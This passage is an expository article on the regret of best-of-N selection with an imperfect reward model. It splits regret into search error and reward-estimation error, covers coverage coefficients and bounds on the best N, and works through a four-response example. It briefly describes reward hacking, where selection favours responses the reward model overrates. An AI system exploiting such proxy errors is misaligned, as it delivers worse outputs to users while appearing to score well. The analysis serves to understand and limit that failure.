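# The regret of best-of-N selection with a learned reward model: search error and reward-estimation error

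## Best-of-N selection, reward models and regret

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better responses from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a scoring function rates each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score. The scoring function is usually a reward model, a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is.

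Best-of-N is easy to set up and often works well, but reward models make errors, and picking the top score out of many tends to select responses whose scores are too high. If N grows large enough, the quality of the returned response can fall even as its score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. The regret of best-of-N is the quality it loses compared with the best response the model could have written. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, gave the first analysis of this regret with an imperfect reward model, and later work has largely kept their definitions.

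### From prompt to response

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Sampling from the model means drawing a response according to these probabilities. The reference model, written π_ref, is the language model that generates the candidate responses. Huang and colleagues also call it the base policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt.

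Best-of-N draws N responses independently from the reference model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The same response can be drawn more than once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) implements this in a few lines of Python, with N set to 16 and the sampling temperature set to 0.8. The temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Some randomness is necessary because if all 16 responses were identical, there would be nothing to choose between.

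Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that best-of-N selection with N = 1 is the same as sampling from the reference model, and that raising N moves probability towards responses with high scores. They also allow scoring functions that are not reward models in the narrow sense, such as a second language model acting as a judge. The definition of regret is the same for both kinds of scoring function.

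### Answering users and making training data

Best-of-N selection is used most directly at inference time. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering problems, without this selection and 82.0% with it. For the higher score, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke visible tests in the code repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The 4.8-point gain comes from the whole pipeline, so it does not isolate the scoring model's contribution.

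OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro, a deployed product, as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation when it answers. This description alone does not establish that GPT-5.5 Pro uses best-of-N selection, because a system can also vote among parallel outputs or merge them instead of choosing the one with the highest score.

The other main use of best-of-N selection is making training data. In the recipe from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a developer samples 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the top-scoring one only if its score clears a threshold. The developer then trains the model on these responses and repeats the process with the updated model. Practitioners call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta applied rejection sampling to user traffic while improving the chat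 characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, rebuilding the dataset for every model update. A selection mistake probably matters more in training data than in an answer to a single user, because the next model is trained on it.

Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt doesn't change which response wins. This differs from pooling the responses to thousands of prompts and keeping the top 30% by score, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) do in the main experiments of *Poolwise*, which requires scores to be comparable between prompts. Regret is therefore calculated for one prompt at a time, and can then be averaged over a population of prompts. Everything defined from here on depends on the prompt, even where the notation omits it.

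### The true reward and the reward model

The true reward, r*, is the actual quality of a response, judged by what the developer has decided to aim for. It might be whether a proof passes a proof checker, whether a program passes its unit tests, or how much people like a chat reply. In the Meta system the aim was user engagement, which may not be the same as a good conversation. By convention the true reward lies between 0 and some known maximum, R_max, which is 1 in the examples here.

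Sometimes a developer can compute the true reward, r*, during selection. If a proof checker is available, it makes sense to run it on all N candidates and return one that passes, without using a reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that early experiments on selecting among samples worked this way, but that most real uses have no such check. The developer must then rely on the reward model, r̂, which estimates r* and is the only guide to quality during selection.

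Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either. Nie and colleagues, for example, had annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they were. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

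σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)) over the annotated pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the training data cannot determine their absolute values. For example, adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

Sriraman and Block ask whether a numerical true reward r* exists in any meaningful sense when people supply only comparisons. They prefer to judge results by win rate (how often a response beats one from a comparison model) and reward models by pairwise error (how often the reward model gets the order of two responses wrong). Still, the basic theory of regret needs a numerical r* to measure how much worse one response is than another.

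### A running example

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A is excellent, B is good, C is mediocre, and D is poor but gets a high score from the reward model.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Estimated reward r̂ | Error r̂ − r* | Probability × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.0031 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.72 | +0.02 | 0.0001 |
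| C | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.0055 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.90 | +0.70 | 0.0245 |

A real prompt has far too many possible responses to list, and nobody knows their true rewards. In the small version, we can calculate every quantity in the theory by hand.

The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy is the mean squared reward error, ε_RM². It is the average of the squared difference between estimated and true reward over responses from the reference model:

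ε_RM² = Σ_y π_ref(y) · (r̂(y) − r*(y))²

The last column of the table sums to 0.0333. Its square root, ε_RM, is about 0.18, so the reward model's typical error is a little under a fifth of the full scale.

The error behind this average varies widely between responses. D accounts for about 74% of the total even though it makes up only one sample in twenty, while the reward model is almost perfect on B. The formula weights each response by how often the reference model produces it, so even a huge error on a rare response adds little. A response with probability 0.001 and the largest possible error, 1, would add just 0.001 to ε_RM². The reason for this weighting is that developers typically fit reward models to responses from the reference model or something like it, so they can hope for accuracy on typical responses. Huang and colleagues concede that the mean squared error may not be the tightest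 measure, which would make bounds based on it too cautious.

The measure is also sensitive to changes in the estimated rewards that don't affect selection. Adding 0.1 to all four estimated rewards would raise ε_RM² from 0.0333 to 0.0602, but best-of-N would return the same responses because the order of the rewards wouldn't change. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores, so a developer has to put estimated and true rewards on a common scale for ε_RM² to be meaningful.

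### Regret

A selection procedure is random, since it depends on which responses the reference model happens to produce. Its quality is therefore an expected value. For any policy π, let J(π) be the expected true reward of a response from it:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r*(y)

Best-of-N is a policy, π̂, because for a given N it returns each response with a fixed probability. Its regret against the best response is the highest true reward of any response minus J(π̂), the average true reward of the responses it returns. If the best response has a true reward of 1 and J(π̂) is 0.8, the regret is 0.2.

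The best response can be an unreasonable standard. Among all possible texts there may be a brilliant answer that the reference model would produce once in a trillion tries, and no practical amount of sampling will find it. Huang and colleagues therefore define regret more generally, against a comparison policy π*:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

The comparison policy can be any policy with a high true reward, such as a hypothetical better-trained model. If it always returns the best response, the general definition reduces to the regret against the best response. The regret against a weaker comparison policy can be negative, which means that best-of-N did better.

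Here, N is the number of responses sampled and k is the number submitted, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where the procedure may sample N responses and submit k of them, and only the best of the k counts towards the regret. This fits a mathematics problem where several attempts are allowed and one correct answer is enough. Other authors write "best-of-k" for sampling k responses and returning one, which here is best-of-N with N equal to their k.

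### Coverage

How well best-of-N can do also depends on how often the reference model produces good responses in the first place. The coverage coefficient C* puts a number on this by comparing the probabilities that the comparison policy and the reference model give to the same response:

C* = Σ_y π*(y) · π*(y)/π_ref(y)

C* is the average, over responses drawn from the comparison policy, of how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under the reference model. It equals 1 if the two policies are identical. It grows as the comparison policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely generates, so a large C* means poor coverage.

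The uniform coverage coefficient C_∞ takes the largest ratio instead of the average one:

C_∞ = max_y π*(y)/π_ref(y)

An average cannot exceed the maximum, so C* is never larger than C_∞. When the comparison policy always returns a single best response, only one ratio matters and the two coefficients are equal. Both are then one divided by the probability of the best response under the reference model, as Di and colleagues observe. In the running example, the best response is A, with probability 0.05, so C* = 1/0.05 = 20. This means it takes 20 draws on average to get A.

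The two coefficients differ for other comparison policies. For a policy that returns A half the time and B half the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.05 = 10 for A and 0.5/0.35 ≈ 1.43 for B, which gives C* ≈ 5.7 and C_∞ = 10. The gap can be far bigger. If a comparison policy puts a thousandth of its probability on a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples, that response makes C_∞ at least 1,000 but adds only 1 to C*. Huang and colleagues expect C_∞ to be much larger than C* in general, and give a family of policies for which C_∞ is exponentially large while C* stays small. A guarantee in terms of C* is therefore considerably more useful than the same guarantee in terms of C_∞.

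### What a selection algorithm has to work with

Huang and colleagues' sample-and-evaluate framework specifies what information a selection rule gets, which the theory needs in order to say what any such rule can achieve. For a given prompt, an algorithm can draw N responses from the reference model and observe the probability π_ref(y) and estimated reward r̂(y) of each. It cannot see the internal workings of the reference model or the reward model, and it cannot get the probability or reward of a response it has not drawn. The framework measures the algorithm's computation by N.

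Counting samples makes the results independent of how the models are built. But it is a crude measure of computation, since a ten-word response and a ten-page response each count as one sample.

Papers differ on whether the selection rule has access to the probabilities of the sampled responses. Sriraman and Block define the setting with only samples and scores, and Schweisthal and colleagues note that companies offering models through an API typically return the text without its probabilities. Best-of-N does not use the probabilities, so this difference affects only rules that do.

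In the running example, an algorithm with N = 4 might draw C, B, C and C. It would then have the scores 0.50, 0.72, 0.50 and 0.50, and the probabilities 0.55 for C and 0.35 for B. Best-of-N would return B. The algorithm could not tell from those four samples that A exists, or that the score of 0.72 is nearly right while the scores of 0.50 are a little too high.

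## Splitting the regret into search error and two reward errors

Best-of-N can lose true reward because the samples contain no excellent response or because the reward model's scores are wrong, and you can't tell which happened from the size of the regret alone. A few lines of algebra help separate these causes by splitting the regret into one term for the search and two for the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues, Di and colleagues, and Sriraman and Block all build proofs on some version of this split.

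### The identity

For a given prompt, let y* be the best response and ŷ the response that best-of-N returns. The regret on this occasion is r*(y*) − r*(ŷ). Adding and subtracting the estimated rewards of both responses gives

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) = [r*(y*) − r̂(y*)] + [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ)]

The estimated rewards cancel, so the equation is exact for any reward model and any selection rule. Best-of-N compares only estimated rewards, so all we know in advance about ŷ is that no other sample has a higher r̂. The equation is useful because we can use that fact in one of its brackets.

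The bracket r*(y*) − r̂(y*) is the underestimate of the best response. It is positive if the reward model scores the best response too low and negative if it scores it too high. Its absolute value is the error on the best response, ε_opt. Drawing more samples doesn't change the bracket.

The bracket r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ) is the best response's score minus the chosen one's. If the samples include y*, this gap cannot be positive, because best-of-N returns the top-scoring sample. A positive gap therefore means that no sample scored as high as y*, and its size is the search error. Di and colleagues, whose procedure can submit several responses, argue that if the candidates include the best response, either the procedure submits it and the regret is zero, or every submitted response scores at least as high as it does.

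The bracketed term r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ) is the reward model's error on the chosen response, and it is positive when the model scores that response too high. The error can have either sign, but choosing the response with the highest score pushes it upwards.

### The running example, case by case

In the running example, A is the best response, with a true reward of 1.0 and an estimated reward of 0.75. The responses, from highest to lowest estimated reward, are D, A, B and C.

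| Samples include | Response returned | Underestimate of A | Score gap | Error on the chosen response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| A but not D | A | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| B but neither A nor D | B | 0.25 | +0.03 | +0.02 | 0.30 |
| only C | C | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 0.60 |

When best-of-N returns D, there is no search error, because D scores higher than A. The regret comes from scoring A 0.25 too low and D 0.70 too high, and the negative gap (A's score minus D's) reduces the sum of those errors by 0.15. The row is the same whether or not A was sampled. Sampling the best response rules out a positive gap, but the gap can also be negative when the best response isn't sampled.

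When best-of-N returns the best response, A, the reward model's error on A appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so scoring A too low adds no regret.

In the case of B, the search error is only 0.03, even though the absence of A from the samples lowered the true reward by 0.30. Finding A would have raised the estimated reward by only 0.03. In the identity, the rest of the loss is reward error.

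With N = 4, best-of-N returns D with probability 0.185, A with 0.158, B with 0.565 and C with 0.092. The average regret is then

0.250 + 0.012 + 0.111 = 0.373

The average score gap of 0.012 is a little misleading, because the negative gaps from D offset positive ones from B and C. Counting only the positive gaps gives an average search error of 0.040.

These terms add up to the regret, but fixing one error may not reduce the regret by the size of its term, because changing one score can move loss from one term to another. Suppose a developer corrects the score of A from 0.75 to 1.0 and changes nothing else. The underestimate of A falls from 0.25 to zero, but the average regret falls only from 0.373 to 0.351. Best-of-N still misses A in most batches of four, and the average score gap rises to 0.220 because A's score is now higher.

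### Comparing policies

The same step works for averages. For a comparison policy π* and a selection procedure π̂,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r* − r̂] + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r*]

where E_π is the average over responses from π. Take the comparison policy that returns A half the time and B half the time. Its regret equation against best-of-N with N = 4 is 0.115 − 0.003 + 0.111 = 0.223. The score gap is slightly negative even though most batches lack A, because best-of-N's average score is already a little higher than the comparison policy's.

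The sign of the gap isn't guaranteed in general, since π* may favour responses that the samples lack. Huang and colleagues therefore replace π* with an imitator, which uses rejection sampling to approximate π*'s choice from the same N samples that best-of-N uses. It accepts a response more readily the likelier that response is under π* relative to the reference model. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response in the batch, so no rule that picks from the same batch can get a higher estimated reward. With the imitator in place of π*, the score gap is therefore zero or negative on every batch.

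Using the imitator adds a term, J(π*) minus the imitator's J, which is the true reward lost because N samples aren't enough to imitate π* perfectly. This term now measures failures of search in units of true reward. Sriraman and Block adapt the argument to win rates. They first replace π* with the closest policy that gives no response more than M times its probability under the reference model, and then imitate that policy from the samples.

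All this assumes that the selection rule returns the response with the top score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a differentially private variant of best-of-N, meaning one that limits what its outputs can reveal about individual records in a dataset. With unlimited samples, the variant follows the policy that maximises estimated reward minus σ times the KL divergence from the reference model (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). This policy gives up some estimated reward to stay close to the reference model, so the score gap can be positive however many responses are sampled. The proof writes the true reward as the estimate minus its error, then bounds the score gap by σ times the KL divergence between π* and the reference model, and handles the reward errors separately.

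### Shifts, rescaling and absolute values

Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) for the error on a response, with its sign. The identity becomes

regret = [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] + e(ŷ) − e(y*)

so only the difference between the two errors matters. If every score for the prompt rises by a constant c, the error on the chosen response rises by c, the underestimate of the best response falls by c, and the score gap stays the same. The sum doesn't change.

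Proofs often lose this cancellation by taking absolute values, as Di and colleagues do for both reward errors. This is reasonable, since a small mean squared error limits the size of the errors but not their direction. But the sum of the absolute errors can be much larger than the regret. When best-of-N returns A, the absolute errors add up to 0.50 and the regret is zero. If a developer adds 5 to every score, which training on comparisons cannot rule out, the absolute errors on A and D become 4.75 and 5.70. They add up to 10.45, while the regret from returning D is still 0.80.

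We can recover some of this loss by subtracting the average error from every score, which turns the mean squared error into the variance of the error. In the running example, this lowers the error term from 0.033 to 0.026. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the regret unchanged, so a bound that assumes nothing about the range of the scores holds for every shift, and this shift gives the tightest bound.

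Like a shift, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as squaring them when they are all positive, preserves their order, so best-of-N returns the same response and has the same regret. Sriraman and Block use this to argue against squared error as a measure of a reward model's quality, because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the selection. Unlike a shift, some of these transformations change all three brackets. Squaring the four scores changes the split for D from 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.70 to 0.44 − 0.25 + 0.61, which still sums to 0.80.

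Suppose C's score were 0.40 and the other three scores were all very close to 0.68, in their original order. Best-of-N would make the same choices, but the mean squared error would be about 0.017, half the original figure. So about half of the measured error in the running example doesn't affect selection. The harmful part is that D ranks above A and B, which no increasing transformation can fix.

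### The bound from the largest error

The identity gives a quick bound. Let ε_max be the largest absolute error on any response. If the samples include the best response, the score gap is at most zero and each reward error is at most ε_max, so

regret ≤ 2ε_max

If the samples don't include the best response, the bound on the regret must also include the search error. A bound that uses only the largest reward error needs the factor of two. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 0.8 and a score of 0.5, and another response has a true reward of 0.2 and a score just above 0.5. Each reward error is about 0.3, and selecting the second response because it scores higher gives a regret of 0.6.

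In the running example, the largest error is the 0.70 on D, so the bound is 1.40. This is useless, since the regret can never exceed 1. Because shifts cancel, the regret is also at most the largest signed error minus the smallest, which is 0.70 − (−0.25) = 0.95. This bound is a bit better, but it still exceeds the worst possible regret, which is 0.80.

The deeper problem is that ε_max gives every response the same weight, however rare it is. Suppose the reference model produces some piece of nonsense once in a trillion samples, and the reward model gives it a nearly perfect score. That response alone makes ε_max close to 1, although best-of-16 will almost never sample it. The bound also doesn't change as N grows, so it can't help a developer decide when to stop sampling. Samples can't give a reliable estimate of ε_max either, because the worst errors may be on responses that never appear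 in them.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for best-of-N that grows with the largest reward error. It starts from a soft version of best-of-N, which picks a sample at random but favors high scores, and takes the limit in which it always picks the highest-scoring sample. Bounds based on the mean squared error don't depend on the single response with the largest error, but they depend on N and coverage instead.

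### Splitting by what the samples contain

A different way to divide the regret uses only true rewards. Let b be the sampled response with the highest true reward. Then

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) = [r*(y*) − r*(b)] + [r*(b) − r*(ŷ)]

The first part is the loss from not sampling the best response, and the rest is the loss from choosing wrongly among the samples. Neither can be negative. Sriraman and Block describe the same tension: sampling may fail to find good responses when N is small, and selection may over-optimise the reward model when N is large.

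The two splits can divide the same loss very differently. If the samples are B and C, best-of-N returns B, and the second split attributes the whole loss of 0.30 to sampling. The three-term identity gives a search error of 0.03 and reward errors totaling 0.27. The second split also depends on the samples that best-of-N rejects. If best-of-N returns D from a batch that includes A, the second split attributes the whole loss of 0.80 to the choice. If it returns D from a batch whose best response is B, the split attributes 0.30 to sampling and 0.50 to the choice. The three-term identity gives the same numbers for D in both batches.

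For N = 4, the average loss is 0.283 from sampling and 0.089 from choosing. A perfect reward model would therefore reduce the average regret by 0.089, which is probably the figure a developer most needs when deciding whether to improve the reward model. On tasks with an answer key, the developer can measure it by checking every sample and comparing the best one with the one selected.

The three-term identity is more useful for proofs because it relates the regret to quantities we can make assumptions about, such as the average squared reward error. It also applies within the second split. If we replace y* with b, the score gap is never positive, so the loss from choosing wrongly is at most the underestimate of b plus the error on the chosen response. Huang and colleagues' proof has much the same structure, with the imitator in place of b.

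### Learning theory and the two meanings of "opt"

The add-and-subtract argument is much older than best-of-N. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, a paper from 2007, apply it to training a prediction model. The goal is a function f with a low expected loss on new data, E(f), but the training algorithm can only measure the average loss on n examples, E_n(f). Let f_n be the function with the lowest training loss and f_F the function in the same family with the lowest expected loss. The estimation error is the average over training sets of

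E(f_n) − E(f_F) = [E(f_n) − E_n(f_n)] + [E_n(f_n) − E_n(f_F)] + [E_n(f_F) − E(f_F)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because f_n has the lowest training loss. Training loss corresponds to the reward model, with signs reversed because a low loss is good. Each of the other two brackets is at most the largest difference between training loss and expected loss, so the sum of all three is at most twice that difference.

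This worst-case bound is more useful in learning theory than for best-of-N. For the linear families with d parameters that Bottou and Bousquet consider, the average largest difference shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) as the number of training examples, n, grows. They still call the resulting rate pessimistic in many important cases. In best-of-N, the reward model is fixed, so drawing more responses doesn't reduce its largest error.

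Bottou and Bousquet add a further term, the optimisation error, for an algorithm that stops before reaching the lowest training loss. Using a small N in best-of-N is a bit like stopping early. Bottou and Bousquet argue that there is little point in minimising the training loss very precisely, since it only approximates the expected loss. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one example at a time, is among the worst methods for minimising training loss but among the best for performance on new data when computing time is limited.

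Some authors call the search error the optimisation error, and Bottou and Bousquet write their optimisation error as E_opt. It is easy to confuse this with Di and colleagues' ε_opt, which is the reward model's error on the optimal response. In the running example, ε_opt is 0.25 for every N. Unlimited sampling would eliminate the search error but leave ε_opt unchanged. If the best response is rare, the search error could still be large even with ε_opt = 0.

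### Offline reinforcement learning

The closest ancestor of the three-term identity comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed dataset of past actions and rewards, without trying anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a decomposition for decisions over many steps. With a single step and a single situation, the terms match those of best-of-N almost exactly:

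- Their "spurious correlation" is the error on the chosen action, estimated minus true reward.
- Their "intrinsic uncertainty" is the underestimate of the best action.
- Their "optimisation error" is the score gap. It is never positive if the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, because it can choose from all the actions. Best-of-N can choose only from its samples, which is why it can have a search error.

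Jin, Yang and Wang explain why the error on the chosen action is the hardest part to control. Suppose each action's reward is estimated by its average in the data, which is unbiased. The best action doesn't depend on the data, so its error averages to zero over possible datasets. The error on the chosen action generally doesn't average to zero, because the choice depends on the same random fluctuations as the errors. For example, an action that appears only once in the data has a very noisy estimate and can be chosen by luck. They illustrate this with actions that all have a true average reward of zero. The error on the chosen action is then the maximum of several random errors, which can be large even though each error averages to zero.

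*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the decomposition and treats controlling this term as the key to better performance. The mechanism is slightly different for best-of-N because the reward model is already trained and its errors are fixed, so the randomness comes from which responses the reference model samples. But selection still favours responses with positive errors, and a reward model that is right on average over the reference model's responses can be badly wrong on the selected ones.

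### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described the same effect earlier. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. They call the average shortfall the expected disappointment. In best-of-N, this is the average error on the chosen response.

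They simulated a choice among three options, with independent, normally distributed estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The original paper reported some wrong figures, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in a published correction, replaced with these:

| Spacing between the true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
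| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

When the true values are equal, the disappointment is at its largest but the regret is zero, since every option is equally good. In the identity, an average error of 0.85 on the chosen option is offset by an average score gap of −0.85. If the estimates are unbiased and every option is available, the underestimate of the best option averages zero and the score gap is never positive, so the expected regret cannot exceed the expected disappointment. It can be much smaller, so finding that winning responses have inflated scores is not enough to show that selection is doing harm.

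Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior expectations and usually pulls high estimates down. If the adjustment is the same increasing function for every option, it removes the disappointment but leaves the choice and the regret unchanged. It can improve the choice only if it treats options differently, for example by pulling an unreliable estimate down further than a reliable one.

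The disappointment also grows with the number of options. If all options have the same true value and their errors are independent and normal with the same spread, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options, about 1.77 for 16 and about 2.51 for 100. These figures don't apply directly to best-of-N, because a reward model's errors on responses to the same prompt are unlikely to be independent or normally distributed.

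## Choosing how many responses to sample

With an imperfect reward model, the regret often falls at first and then rises as more responses are sampled, so a developer has to decide when to stop. More samples would never increase the regret if the reward model were perfect.

### How the regret changes in the running example

In the running example, best-of-N returns D if any of the samples is D, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. It returns A with probability 0.95^N − 0.90^N, B with probability 0.90^N − 0.55^N and C with probability 0.55^N. Weighting the regrets of 0.80, 0, 0.30 and 0.60 by these probabilities gives

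regret(N) = 0.8 − 0.8·0.95^N + 0.3·0.90^N + 0.3·0.55^N

| N | Chance of returning D | Average score gap | Average error on the chosen response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.085 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.012 | 0.111 | 0.373 |
| 8 | 0.337 | −0.036 | 0.187 | 0.401 |
| 16 | 0.560 | −0.078 | 0.332 | 0.504 |
| 64 | 0.962 | −0.144 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| unlimited | 1 | −0.150 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

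The underestimate of A adds 0.25 to the regret in every row, and the terms then sum to the regret, apart from rounding.

Between N = 1 and N = 4, the regret falls because best-of-N returns the mediocre C much less often, 9% of the time instead of 55%. The average score gap drops by 0.129, while the error on the chosen response rises by only 0.026. Between N = 4 and N = 16, the regret rises because the error on the chosen response grows by 0.221 while the score gap falls by only 0.090. More than half of that fall comes from D outscoring A, which has no benefit. The search error is already down to 0.040 at N = 4, so there is little left to gain from more searching.

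The best choice here is N = 4, with N = 5 almost as good. From N = 14 onwards, best-of-N does worse than returning a single random sample. This is not visible in the scores, because the average estimated reward keeps rising, from 0.61 at N = 1 to 0.89 at N = 64.

### Bounding the reward errors

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real prompt. Huang and colleagues instead bound the regret using N, the mean squared reward error ε_RM² and the coverage coefficient C*. The mean squared error ε_RM² is an average over the reference model's responses, but the regret depends on errors on the responses that best-of-N and the comparison policy return, so the bound requires a change of measure.

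Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) for the error on a response, as before. For any policy π,

E_π|e| = Σ_y π(y)·|e(y)| = Σ_y [π(y)/√π_ref(y)] · [√π_ref(y)·|e(y)|]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other:

E_π|e| ≤ √(Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y)) · √(Σ_y π_ref(y)·e(y)²)

The left factor is the square root of π's coverage coefficient and the right factor is ε_RM, so the average error under the comparison policy is at most √(C*·ε_RM²).

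Best-of-N can return a response y only if at least one of the N draws is y, and the probability of that is at most N·π_ref(y). Selection therefore multiplies a response's probability by at most N, so the coverage coefficient is at most N and the average error on the chosen response is at most √(N·ε_RM²).

With N = 4 in the running example, this bound is 0.365, and the true average absolute error is 0.190. With N = 16, they are 0.730 and 0.459. Part of the gap comes from using N as the coverage coefficient. If every response is so rare that the same one almost never appears twice, the exact coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so using N loosens the bound by a factor of at most about √2.

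The bound also grows without limit as N increases, while the actual error can never exceed ε_max, the largest error on any response. In the running example, ε_max is 0.70, which is the tighter bound from N = 15 upwards. For very large N, a guarantee based on ε_max, like the one in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, can therefore be better. That paper also defines a family of error measures that give large errors progressively more weight, ranging from the mean squared error to the square of ε_max.

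### Bounding the search error

Huang and colleagues bound the search error with the imitator described earlier. It goes through the samples in turn and accepts response y with probability

min{π*(y) / (M·π_ref(y)), 1}

where M is a threshold. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it falls back on a plain draw from the reference model. The imitator and M exist only in the proof, and nobody has to run or tune them.

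The earlier comparison policy returns A and B half the time each, with probability ratios of 10 for A and about 1.43 for B. With M = 10, the imitator accepts every A and one B in seven. Accepted A's and accepted B's then each make up 5% of all draws, so the imitation is exact whenever the imitator accepts something. But it rejects 90% of draws, so the chance of accepting nothing in N draws is 0.9^N, or 66% for N = 4 and 1.5% for N = 40.

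With a smaller M, the imitator accepts a larger share of draws but imitates less faithfully. With M = 5, it accepts 15% of draws, but two thirds of the accepted responses are B.

In general, the imitator underrepresents responses that are more than M times likelier under the comparison policy than under the reference model. C* is the average of this ratio under the comparison policy, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction C*/M of that policy's probability lies on such responses. The chance of accepting nothing is at most e^(−N/(2M)), provided that C*/M is no more than one half. The true reward lost through imperfect imitation is therefore at most

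R_max · (C*/M + e^(−N/(2M)))

Setting M to N divided by a logarithm makes the exponential part negligible and leaves a loss of about R_max·C*/N, times that logarithm.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) isolates search error by assuming selection uses the exact reward. If the comparison policy puts probability p ≤ 1/2 on responses above the threshold M, then 2M·log(1/ε) samples reduce the regret to at most p + ε, for rewards between 0 and 1. For M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 184 samples. In the running example, where A has probability 0.05, about half as many samples (90) reduce the chance of missing A to less than 1%.

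### The guarantee and the best N

Putting the pieces together, Huang and colleagues prove that once N exceeds a constant times C*·log(R_max/ε_RM²),

regret ≲ R_max·C*·log(R_max/ε_RM²)/N + √(N·ε_RM²)

where ≲ means "at most a constant times". The search part shrinks as N grows, and the part from the error on the chosen response grows. The error under the comparison policy, √(C*·ε_RM²), doesn't need its own term because N is larger than C*.

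The sum is smallest when its two parts are about equal, which happens when

N ≈ (R_max·C*·log(R_max/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3)

up to a constant. The regret is then at most a constant times (R_max·C*·ε_RM²·log(R_max/ε_RM))^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm and holding coverage fixed, it shrinks in proportion to ε_RM^(2/3). Cutting the reward model's typical error tenfold therefore cuts the guaranteed regret by a factor of about 4.6. It also raises the best N by about 4.6, because a more accurate reward model can safely choose among more responses.

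The guarantee improves if even the largest probability ratio, C_∞, is moderate. Setting M = C_∞ makes the imitation exact, so the only way for the search to fail is to accept nothing. The bound becomes

regret ≲ R_max·e^(−N/C_∞) + √(N·ε_RM²)

In this case, the search error falls exponentially with N, so N only has to be about C_∞·log(R_max/ε_RM). The regret is then at most about ε_RM·√C_∞ times the square root of a logarithm, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to ε_RM.

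The difference can be large. Suppose C* and C_∞ are both 20, as they are for A in the running example, R_max is 1 and ε_RM is 0.001. With the constants from Huang and colleagues' proofs, the general guarantee is tightest at about 7,200 samples, where it limits the regret to 0.137. The guarantee under uniform coverage limits the regret to 0.022 with about 150 samples.

For other comparison policies C_∞ may be enormous, but a developer doesn't always have to sample enough responses to account for it. The earlier example policy puts a thousandth of its probability on a one-in-a-million response. Ignoring that response lowers expected reward by at most a thousandth of R_max, and the remaining responses may have much smaller ratios. Huang and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that allows this tradeoff directly.

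None of these guarantees is informative for the running example. The reward model's ε_RM is 0.18, so at N = 20, where the uniform-coverage theorem starts to apply, the term √(N·ε_RM²) is 0.82, while the actual regret is 0.55. The theorems show how regret depends on coverage and error, but they can't identify N = 4 with a reward model this inaccurate.

### Regret that no selection rule can avoid

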